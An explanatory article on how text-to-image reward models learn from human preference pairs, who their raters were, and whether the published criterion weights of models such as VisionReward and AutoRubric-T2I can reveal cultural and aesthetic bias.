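# Cultural and aesthetic bias in the weighted criteria of image-generation reward models, and what the weights can show

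## How image reward models learn from human choices

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Most current models start with random noise and remove it in steps, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images, from which the models learn which pictures go with which words, but little about which of two passable pictures people would prefer. A reward model estimates that preference by giving each image a score for a given prompt, which should be higher for the image people would choose.

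Tastes in images differ between cultures and artistic traditions, and a reward model reproduces the tastes of the people whose choices it was trained on and of whoever wrote their instructions. Some newer reward models list their criteria in words and attach a learned weight to each. One model's developers say that readers can diagnose cultural bias directly from these weights. Judging that claim requires knowing how the weights are produced, a process that starts with people choosing between images.

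### What reward models are for

Reward models now turn up at nearly every stage of building and running a generator, as Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues show in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). The plainest use is ranking. Researchers give several generators the same prompts and compare the average rewards of their images. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, did this with six generators, their reward model put them in the same order as human judges did, while a simple measure of similarity between text and image did not. (There were only six generators, and the judges were the researchers themselves.)

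Developers also filter training data by score, so a style that scores badly becomes rare in the data before any generator learns from it. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Preference Score v2* that an automatic predictor of aesthetic ratings was used to help clean the data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) wanted to select photographs with an open-source predictor of the same type, but found that it strongly favoured oil paintings and retrained it before using it.

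Fine-tuning uses the reward to change the generator. Xu and colleagues stopped the noise removal at a randomly chosen late step, scored the image predicted at that point, and adjusted the generator's parameters to raise the score. People preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's in about 59% of comparisons. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes several images for a prompt and training makes those with above-average reward more likely.

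The remaining use improves a single output without changing the generator. One method is to make many images and keep the one with the highest reward. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) made a hundred per prompt, varying the noise and the wording, and people preferred the image that the reward model picked to an ordinary output 71% of the time. Another method is to adjust a single image's starting noise, step by step, to raise its reward. Changing the generator and changing the noise are both reward optimisation, and both push images towards whatever the reward favours, including things that nobody meant it to favour.

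### Turning choices into a score

The basic record is a preference pair: two images for one prompt, and a note of which one a person chose. To get from such records to a number, nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If image A has reward R(A) and image B has reward R(B), the chance that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B).

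If images A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person chooses A. If A has a reward of 2.3 and B has a reward of 1.3, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training works backwards from the choices to the rewards. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen image over rejected image).

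In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A choice with a lower predicted probability produces a larger loss and changes the reward model's parameters more. Kirstain and colleagues write their loss in another form, which also lets them record a tie as half a choice for each image. Ma and colleagues show that the two forms are the same for clear choices.

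Two properties of the formula matter for bias. First, it depends only on differences in reward between images for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how rewards for different prompts compare. Second, the formula converts the share of raters who prefer an image into a difference in reward. If 73 of 100 raters choose image A over image B, the loss is smallest when A's reward is higher by almost exactly 1. The 27 who chose B affect the rewards only by making this difference smaller, and the difference does not show how strongly any rater felt or why.

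### What the raters saw and were told

Three groups of datasets supply most of the published choices. Pick-a-Pic came from a web application where a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked one or declared a tie. After each choice, a new image replaced the rejected one until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users by the time of their 2023 paper. The instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer," as quoted in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Users were judging images made from their own prompts, which is a strength of the dataset. But Wu and colleagues calculate that 35% of the records use a prompt that occurs more than fifty times. Kirstain and colleagues therefore gave frequent prompts less weight in training.

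The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) series began with about 25,000 choices from a Discord channel for Stable Diffusion users. For the second version, HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired people to rank groups of images and collected 798,090 pairwise choices. They told the annotators to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" along with image quality and match to the text. Annotators were to rank a clearly better-looking and better-made image higher even if another fit the prompt better, and to let the match to the text determine the ranking only when two images were about equally attractive.

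Many of the prompts in HPD v2 come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what Stable Diffusion users typed, in which 15% of prompts name one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove such style references. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. This removed a lopsided set of styles, but it also meant that raters less often judged whether an image matched a requested style.

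The third version, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons. Its guideline lists fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and includes a warning to "not only consider the text and image correlation". Before starting, raters had to match answers supplied by twenty professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained only on newly rated pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95, which excluded pairs that split the raters evenly. Both steps make the data cleaner, but they also remove people and pairs that depart from a shared taste. A person trained in another tradition might well fail the test.

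ImageRewardDB, the dataset of Xu and colleagues, has 136,892 pairs, also with prompts from DiffusionDB. Its raters scored each image for match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt, usually giving fidelity and harmlessness priority over match to the text. On paper, personal taste plays the smallest part here, but judgments of fidelity can still reflect custom. One example of an unfaithful image is a person eating noodles by hand, because "People eat noodles with utensils instead of grabbing them with their hands". A rule of table manners entered the data as a fact about realism. Xu and colleagues also count departure from "average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" among the faults that a reward model should help to correct.

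Wording of this kind affects what raters choose, as Mannering and colleagues found with pictures of faces.

### Who the raters were

The documentation is thin, and thinnest on culture.

| Dataset | Reported by | What they document | What they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | 6,394 users, reached through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit | Age, gender, country, language |
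| HPD v2 | Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors: 32 women and 25 men, 37 of them aged 25–35, most with a college education, none with special training in art | Nationality, cultural background |
| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 56% women; 89% aged 18–40; students, freelancers, artists, teachers, engineers | Ethnicity, cultural background |
| ImageRewardDB | Xu and colleagues | Recruited with a professional annotation company; 95.8% with at least a college-level education | Age, gender, nationality |

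Ma and colleagues chart the ages of their raters, but they state in their list of limitations that they did not collect information on age.

There are hints about where some raters lived. Wu and colleagues paid their raters 20 yuan an hour and warned them that machine translation might garble names in the prompts. The instructions for ImageRewardDB mention machine translations into Chinese, discuss nudity in terms of "the Chinese cultural environment", and advise raters who do not recognise a Western artist's style to look it up or judge the image without it. So it seems likely that mostly Chinese raters judged images made for mostly English prompts from a community fond of fantasy art.

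Outsiders also cannot sort the choices by the raters' backgrounds afterwards. HPD v2 does not record which rater made which choice. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes fitting separate rewards to the 631 most active users, but nobody can tell from an identifier where a person comes from.

The accuracy figures suggest that these datasets do not measure the same human preferences. On ImageRewardDB's test pairs, ImageReward, which was trained on that dataset, predicts 65.1% of choices, and PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, predicts 61.6%. On Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, PickScore predicts 70.5% and ImageReward 61.1%. The datasets differ in prompts, images, raters and instructions, so one cannot tell which difference is responsible, though all four probably contribute.

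### Older reward models still in use

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 (the reward model trained on HPD v2) all date from 2023. PickScore and HPSv2 adapt CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. ImageReward builds on a similar model named BLIP. Researchers still use these reward models, though they are old for this field and the generators that made their training images are long out of date. *QF3* (2026) fine-tunes the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximise PickScore. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore as one of its rewards to improve single outputs, and evaluates the results with HPSv2 and ImageReward. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) uses HPSv2 as a reward in training.

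Newer reward models are often trained partly on the same human choices as older ones. HPSv3 learned from about 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2 and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry reward trained on newer data, about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than a hundred generators. But it also uses the older PickScore alongside that reward.

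### One score, or a weighted sum

PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 each return a single number and no reasons. If an ink painting scores 7 and a glossy digital rendering scores 9, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the ink painting lost points for its subject, its lack of colour or its empty space. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation of their data, since raters gave one overall verdict and did not rate aspects such as artistic style separately.

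In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generator on HPSv3 and then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The score alone doesn't show that the reward has started to favor attractive people over the requested scene.

The alternative is to write the criteria down, score each one separately, and add up the results:

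R = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the image's score on criterion j, wⱼ is that criterion's weight, and Σ means adding the products over all criteria. A criterion can be a question such as "Is the lighting realistic?" VisionReward and AutoRubric-T2I are reward models of this type.

A vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text, answers the questions, millions of times over. Given the prompt, the image and the criterion, it can return the probability that the answer is "yes", a number between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues retrained a vision-language model to output a single reward, producing HPSv3. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that this retraining left HPSv3 markedly worse at visual understanding than the model it started from. One can also ask a vision-language model which image is better without retraining it.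 Kao and colleagues report that such verdicts can match human choices up to 10% less well than a trained reward model does, and this is the reason for fitting weights to human choices.

An invented case with two criteria shows the arithmetic. Let realistic lighting have a weight of 1.2 and a match with the requested style a weight of 0.4. Image A scores 0.9 on lighting and 0.5 on style; image B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Then

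R(A) = 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.28

R(B) = 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80

The difference is 0.48, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 62% chance that a person chooses A. This time we can see that A leads because it gains 0.60 from its lighting and loses only 0.12 on style. If the two weights were swapped, B would score higher.

The weights come from the same kind of preference pairs as before. In Kao and colleagues' procedure, the raters choose between two images without seeing the criteria or scoring lighting or style. The vision-language model scores both images on every criterion, and a logistic regression (a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) finds the weights that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

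## Two reward models whose criteria and weights can be read

VisionReward uses the same list of criteria for every prompt, which its developers wrote in advance. AutoRubric-T2I has a vision-language model write the criteria from pairs of images and raters' choices between them. Both papers then fit the weights by logistic regression and publish them next to the criteria.

### VisionReward's fixed questions

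*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the successor to ImageReward, and several of the same people worked on both. It divides the judgement of an image into five dimensions, 18 sub-dimensions and 61 yes/no questions. One question covers the match to the prompt. Composition has 13 questions, such as whether the main subject is prominent, quality has 14 on clarity, colour and lighting, and safety and emotion together have 8. Fidelity has the most, with 25 on fine detail and on errors in bodies, faces and hands. Only 60 of the questions are distinct, because the one on whether the image has light and shadow is counted twice.

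Most of the questions belong to sets that grade a single quality. For clarity, a rater picks one of five levels, from very clear to completely blurry, and that level determines the answers to four questions: is the image very clear, is it clear, does it avoid being blurry, and does it avoid being completely blurry? An image rated "clear" gets one no and three yeses. Each question has its own weight, so the total weight given to clarity is the sum of all four.

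The 48,000 images came in equal parts from ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2. A specialised company supplied and trained the raters, who produced about 3 million answers. Their guide gave more than ten examples for each judgement to align their standards. Their answers agreed 89% of the time, which is high for questions such as whether a background is beautiful. Some of that agreement must come from the guide, so the data also reflects whatever taste its examples showed.

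The scorer is CogVLM2, an open vision-language model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to answer the questions. They trained it on 97,680 questions about 40,743 of the images, with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers for each question. On a separate test, its answers matched the raters' answers 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the dimension, compared with 62% to 73% for GPT-4o. To score how well an image matched its prompt, the team used VQAScore, an existing measure, instead of the fine-tuned model.

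A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The reward of an image is therefore the sum of the weights of all the questions with a yes, and the difference between two images depends only on the questions where their answers differ:

d = R(A) − R(B) = Σ wⱼ × (xⱼ(A) − xⱼ(B))

Here xⱼ is the answer to question j, so the bracket is always 1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression on these differences sets the weights.

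Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to 44,000 preference pairs, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB. Pick-a-Pic supplied a third of the images but none of the choices. The weights therefore reflect preferences from the two datasets whose raters appear to have been mostly Chinese. Far fewer pairs would have been enough, since weights fitted to 200 pairs predicted 77.6% of test choices in HPD v2, weights fitted to 4,000 predicted 81.3%, and doubling the number again brought no improvement.

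Some questions have no weight. For instance, whether the image contains hands only decides whether the questions about hands apply, so that a landscape doesn't lose points for having none. The regression also gave some questions negative weights because the answers are correlated. Xu and colleagues set the negative weights to zero and repeated the fit until the weights settled.

### Accuracy beside single-score models

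The table shows the share of human choices that each reward model predicts on two test sets. MonetBench is Xu and colleagues' own benchmark, for which raters compared 500 pairs of images from the open generator SDXL. The MonetBench figures leave out pairs the raters judged equal. MPS is another reward model from 2024.

| Reward model | HPD v2 | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 56.5% |
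| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% |

On HPD v2, the model with readable weights trails the best single-score models by less than two percentage points. Its lead on MonetBench is about as small, and with at most 500 pairs it could well be due to chance. About 9% of MonetBench's prompts are labeled "history and culture", but Xu and colleagues report accuracy only for the benchmark as a whole, so the figures don't show whether the weights predict choices equally well for images from different traditions.

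### Skewed preferences, and a rule against trade-offs

Xu and colleagues also applied the same questions to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset collected by others. They took 10,000 of its preference pairs and compared the images on each of the 18 sub-dimensions by the share of questions answered yes. They then trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO, which makes a generator more likely to produce the chosen image of each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. Both the preferences and the trained generator's images for the same prompts were skewed on several sub-dimensions.

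Xu and colleagues call this bias, which is perhaps too strong a word, because if the chosen and rejected images were equal on every sub-dimension, these questions could not detect any preference in the choices. The comparison does establish that Pick-a-Pic's users favoured some qualities much more than others, and that a generator trained on their choices was lopsided too. VisionReward's own scorer, with the errors described above, produced both measurements.

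Their remedy is a restriction on which pairs may train a generator. Adding up the weighted answers within one dimension gives a reward for that dimension alone. A pair is admissible only if

R(A, dimension k) ≥ R(B, dimension k) for every dimension k,

in which case image A "dominates" image B. If A has the better colours and B the better composition, the pair drops out, however large the difference in total reward.

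In the image experiment, eight SDXL images for each of 63,165 prompts gave about 1.76 million possible pairs, of which 760,000 passed. Xu and colleagues trained SDXL on these pairs, and for comparison on similar numbers of pairs that HPSv2 had ranked or that Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. The average PickScore of the resulting images was 22.61, against 22.58 with HPSv2's pairs and 22.45 with the human ones, which is a small advantage. The clearest evidence for the rule itself comes from a video generator. Ordinary training lowered its score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, and training with the rule raised it to 1.766. (VisionReward supplied these scores as well as the training signal.)

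The rule prevents a gain in one dimension from offsetting a loss in another. It does not protect a style that scores lower in every dimension, because the other image then dominates and the pair enters the training data.

### AutoRubric-T2I's criteria from human choices

Kao and colleagues, who published AutoRubric-T2I in May 2026, claim that cultural bias can be read from the weights. They derived their criteria from preference data, using only 256 pairs. They ran the procedure separately on HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic, which produced a set of criteria and weights for each.

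The selection of the 256 pairs favours varied prompts and large margins between the two images. An existing reward model estimates the margin, meaning how clearly one image beats the other, and a clustering step groups similar prompts. The existing model therefore influences which human choices the new one learns from. Pairs with small estimated margins are less likely to be selected, and these are presumably often the pairs on which tastes differ.

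Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, then receives the prompt, both images and the raters' choice of winner. It describes the images, assesses their visual quality and their match to the prompt, and explains why a person would prefer the winner. The raters never gave reasons, so this explanation is the model's guess. Gemini would presumably have found reasons for the other image if that one had been labeled the winner. Next, it extracts general statements from each explanation that can be checked on any image, and merges those with nearly the same meaning.

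AutoRubric-T2I scores images with another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using the probability that it answers "yes" as the score. It does not fine-tune this model, which avoids the loss of visual understanding that HPSv3 suffered in retraining. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* found that the older Qwen model that HPSv3 started from answered 89.4% of visual-understanding questions correctly, compared with 76.5% for HPSv3. But the older model predicted 56.6% of the human choices in ImageRewardDB, compared with 66.8% for HPSv3. AutoRubric-T2I relies on the unmodified scorer for visual understanding and uses the weights to account for human preferences.

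### Fitting the weights, and finding new criteria

For preference pair i, let Δsⱼ be the chosen image's score on criterion j minus the rejected image's score. The difference in reward is then Σⱼ wⱼ × Δsⱼ, and Pᵢ is the chance that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice. The fit minimises

λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log Pᵢ

(Kao and colleagues print the objective without the minus sign. This must be a slip, since minimising it in that form would reward wrong predictions.)

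The first part, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, multiplied by a factor λ that Kao and colleagues in effect set to 1. The second part is the usual loss. A criterion gets a weight above zero only if raising the weight from zero lowers the usual loss faster than it raises the penalty. When two criteria reward nearly the same images, one often gets a weight of exactly zero and disappears from the list, although the images it describes may matter to people just as much as before.

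Kao and colleagues discard negative weights as well, since an image would then lose reward by satisfying a criterion, and they keep the criteria with the largest positive weights, up to 20. (One of the published sets nonetheless has 22.)

Next they look for misranked pairs, in which the rejected image has the higher weighted sum. In each round, they show Gemini 16 of these pairs along with the current criteria. Gemini identifies what the criteria leave out and writes new ones, and the weights are fitted again on the old and new criteria together. After ten rounds, they keep the set that best predicts choices in a held-out sample. The published sets for the Qwen scorers come from rounds 3 and 6, so later rounds did not improve the predictions further.

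Kao and colleagues stop drawing new criteria from a pair once it has come up more than four times, because they suspect such pairs are noise or impossible to learn. That is sensible if the rater clicked carelessly, but a rater with unusual taste would produce the same pattern, and the procedure does not distinguish the two cases.

The search takes two to four hours on four GPUs. Using the result takes more computation, because the scorer must be called once per criterion, up to 20 times for each image.

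### From criterion scores to a choice

The following example uses three of the 19 criteria that the procedure found for Qwen3-VL-8B on HPDv3, along with their weights. The images and their scores are invented. The prompt asks for an ink painting of a heron among three reeds. Image A is a glossy rendering in dramatic light with a single reed, and image B is an ink painting with all three reeds.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Weight × difference |
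|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.53 |
| Coherent subject and structure | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.07 |
| All requested objects present | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

The rewards are

R(A) = 1.52 × 0.95 + 1.32 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.78

R(B) = 1.52 × 0.60 + 1.32 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 2.48

The difference of 0.30 corresponds to a 57% chance that a person chooses A. Image A scores higher despite the missing reeds because its advantage in lighting outweighs them. The other 16 criteria would add to both sums, and several of them, which concern the prompt, would probably help B.

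The result depends on the form of the scores as much as on the weights. Suppose the scorer gave only a yes or no, as VisionReward's does, with a yes for any probability above one half. Both images would then get a yes for lighting and for coherence, so these criteria would cancel out and only the missing reeds would separate the images. With the same weights, B would lead by 0.50, and the chance of A would fall to 38%.

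### What AutoRubric-T2I achieves

The main test is MMRB2, a benchmark from which Kao and colleagues use 1,000 pairs of generated images with expert preferences. None of the 256 training pairs comes from the benchmark. For each scorer, the table compares its direct choice between the two images, made without criteria, with the result of weighted criteria.

| Scorer | No criteria | Criteria from HPDv3 | Criteria from Pick-a-Pic |
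|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 70.8% | 71.4% |

HPSv3 reaches 59.4% on the same benchmark and PickScore 57.4%, so 256 pairs and a good scorer are enough to beat reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs. But the choice of scorer matters more than the criteria. Switching from the small Qwen model to Gemini adds eight or nine points, while the criteria add three points for the small model and almost nothing for Gemini. The criteria are still useful with Gemini because they give each image its own score. When Gemini rates images one at a time without criteria, it gives so many tied scores that it picks the right image in only 36.6% of pairs.

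However, on HPDv3, one of the datasets that supplied the choices, HPSv3 predicts 74.0% of test choices, while AutoRubric-T2I with the small scorer predicts 63.9%. So the weighted criteria leave out much of what influenced those raters. Some of what they leave out will be noise and some will be taste, and a reader can't see either in the weights.

Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning, varying only the reward. They tested the resulting models on TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks that each measure how well images follow short and long prompts.

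| Reward in training | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The style category of UniGenBench++ is the most relevant to aesthetic bias. On short prompts, the original generator scored 87.6 in this category. Training on HPSv3 lowered the score to 81.2 and training on PickScore lowered it to 84.8, whereas the two AutoRubric-T2I rewards raised it to 90.0 and 90.4. It seems that the single-score rewards pulled the generator away from the requested styles and that the weighted criteria did not, perhaps because several of those criteria concern the prompt's wording. This is encouraging,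 but it covers only styles that a prompt names. If a prompt names no style, the generator can still drift towards whatever look the reward favours.

In a small test, 30 graduate students compared images made for 20 prompts by the original generator and three versions trained with different rewards. They picked the image from the generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

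### Criteria written afresh for each prompt

Other reward models have readable criteria but no fixed list. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, have OpenAI's o4-mini write yes/no criteria for each prompt. They query it several times, shuffling the order in which the instructions mention aspects such as object count, spatial relations and aesthetics, and then let it choose the ten most important criteria from the pool. The same model checks each image against them. The reward is the plain average:

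R = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀) / 10, where each y is 1 or 0.

The abstract describes "a prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism", but the formula has no weights. Any weighting comes from the choice of criteria. If o4-mini writes four criteria about objects and one about style for some prompt, then objects count for 40% of that reward and style for 10%. With equal weights and yes/no answers, the ink painting in the example above would score three out of three and the glossy rendering two out of three.

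This works well as a training signal. It raised the open generator FLUX.1 Dev from 0.81 to 0.90 on GenEval, a benchmark of objects, colours, counts and positions. Training on HPSv2 lowered the score slightly, to 0.80. Feng and colleagues also had ten people check 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. These reviewers judged 98.1% of the criteria consistent with the prompt and agreed with o4-mini's verdicts on images in 94.8% of cases. However, a criterion about aesthetics can be consistent with the prompt and still express a narrow taste.

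This reward uses no human preferences, so whatever it favours beyond the literal prompt comes from o4-mini. There is no single table of weights to inspect, so an auditor would have to collect the criteria for many prompts and count how often each kind of requirement occurs.

In *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reward model writes the weights as well as the criteria. Given a prompt and two images, it names about four criteria on average, assigns them weights that add up to 1, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and compares the weighted sums. It learned this from examples that the larger model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after seeing which image people had preferred, much as in AutoRubric-T2I. It predicts 72.0% of the choices in MMRB2, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3. Its weights change from prompt to prompt, so a low weight for style in one case doesn't mean style will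 get a low weight in the next. Kan and colleagues warn against treating the weights as "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision".

Two of AutoRubric-T2I's developers have since worked on *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, which combines checklists for each prompt with a single-score model of human preference. The checklist reward is again the share of questions answered yes. Some generators trained with the preference score drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon, so a vision-language model compares each new image with one from the original generator and cancels the gain in preference reward if it finds such a drift. The preference score and the two kinds of checklist each have a weight of 1, and these weights were not fitted to human choices. The checklists mostly cover what the prompt asks for or rules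 out, and general aesthetic taste is again scored as a single number without reasons.

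## What it means for a reward to under-represent a culture or a style

People use "cultural bias" to mean several faults in a reward model, some of which can't be seen in a table of weights. The easiest fault to define exactly is a difference in score between styles.

### The style gap

Take a prompt that leaves the style open, such as "a mountain at dawn", and collect images in style A and style B that serve it equally well. Do the same for many prompts. The style gap is

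G(A, B) = average over prompts of [mean R(A) − mean R(B)]

where both means are for images made for the same prompt. The subtraction has to come before the averaging, because Bradley-Terry training does not determine how rewards for different prompts compare. If G is −0.6, an image in style A has roughly a 35% chance of being chosen over an equally suitable one in style B.

That conversion holds only for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, and published models use very different scales. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean HPSv3 score of 12.1 (standard deviation 2.98) and a mean HPSv2 score of 0.30 (standard deviation 0.036) for ordinary images from Google's generator Nano Banana. Comparing gaps across reward models therefore requires dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

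"Equally well" is the difficult part of the definition. Both images must show everything the prompt requests, and each must be well made by the standards of its own tradition. Generators draw some traditions badly, so when a clumsy ink painting loses to a polished photograph, the result is evidence of a weakness in the generator rather than a bias in the reward. People who know both traditions must also judge whether the two images are equally suitable, because relying on the reward model or its scorer would make the test circular.

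A style gap can exist whether or not viewers like the two images equally. If the definition required equal liking, every gap would be an error, and nobody could ask whether a gap reflects what people want. Measuring a gap does not establish whether it is unfair.

### Four things that people call bias

A reward model can treat all art styles, ethnic groups and faces alike and still be wrong about how people in a particular culture live. For example, it might give a Japanese kimono the same score as a Korean hanbok when the prompt asks for traditional Korean dress. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Exposing Blindspots* how easily automatic measures miss such errors. They had image-editing models revise pictures five times to represent a given country, and asked people from that country to rate the results. The raters' scores fell sharply, while CLIPScore, which measures how well an image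 matches its text, stayed level or rose slightly.

Scoring one visual tradition lower than another is a different fault, a style gap. If a reward model scores an ink painting of an empty valley below an oil painting of the same valley, the style gap is the only fault, because neither picture has people or customs to get wrong. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found such gaps between art traditions in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used model that rates images without seeing the prompt.

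A reward can also give lower scores to images of some groups of people. Two photographs of a doctor can match in pose, lighting and attractiveness and still get different scores because one doctor is Black and the other White. On matched images, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". This is surprising because most of the raters for both models were probably Chinese. The ranking may come from the older models that HPS and ImageReward adapt, or from the images the raters saw. Either way, one can't infer a reward's bias between groups from the raters' nationality.

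A reward might give Black, White and Asian faces the same average score and still favour one kind of beauty, such as slimmer, younger faces, within each group. Mannering and colleagues tested for this by editing one attribute at a time in 100 photographs of faces. The HPSv2.1 score rose with edits that made a face more attractive (a correlation of 0.68) and fell with edits that made it chubbier (−0.58). Bias within groups often occurs together with bias between them. When the same researchers fine-tuned generators on preference rewards, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

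### Where a gap comes in

For a reward that is a weighted sum, the gap splits into one term per criterion:

G(A, B) = Σ wⱼ × (mean sⱼ(A) − mean sⱼ(B))

Suppose the prompt is "a feast in a palace garden". Style A is Persian miniature painting, and style B is painting in linear perspective, in which parallel lines converge on a vanishing point. The two criteria are convincing depth and fine pattern, and all the numbers are invented.

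| Case | Depth | Pattern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 × (0.20 − 0.90) = −0.70 | 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.70) = +0.10 | −0.60 |
| No criterion for pattern | −0.70 | none | −0.70 |
| Weights swapped | 0.4 × (−0.70) = −0.28 | 1.0 × 0.25 = +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Scorer gives the miniature 0.80 for depth | 1.0 × (−0.10) = −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

The first and last cases have the same criteria and weights, but only the first has a gap, and it is large. The only difference is that the scorer in the last case accepts figures stacked up the page as a way of showing depth.

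The list of criteria can favour a tradition before anyone fits a weight. One of VisionReward's criteria is whether the main subject is prominent. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2016) write in *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* that Western painters have typically made the main object stand out, whereas Chinese landscape painters often set small figures in a large scene. A yes/no question about prominence therefore lowers the reward for many good Chinese landscapes. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that VisionReward puts too much emphasis on brightness, positive emotion and prominence.

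*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that existing evaluators under-represent implicit cultural norms, the expectations that a prompt does not spell out.

The choice of raters affects the gap through the weights and, in AutoRubric-T2I, also through the criteria. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. That fits the predictor's high scores for realistic Western pictures but doesn't prove that the raters caused them.

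### Three standards of fairness

By one standard, two images that differ only in an attribute the prompt doesn't mention should get the same reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues apply this to race and gender, and acknowledge that their image pairs sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Such pairs are even harder to make for styles, because turning a photograph into an ink painting changes almost every part of it.

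Another standard is fidelity to what the user asked for. Guo and colleagues argue that following the user's instructions must come before general taste. By this standard, a reward is at fault when it ranks an image above one that fits the request better. The standard doesn't determine how a reward should rank two images that fit equally well.

The remaining standard is fidelity to the taste of a named population. If a share q of that population would choose style A over an equally suitable image in style B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct gap:

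G = log(q / (1 − q))

When q is 60%, the gap should be 0.41, so a gap of zero would be an error. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), for example, studies scorers for particular communities.

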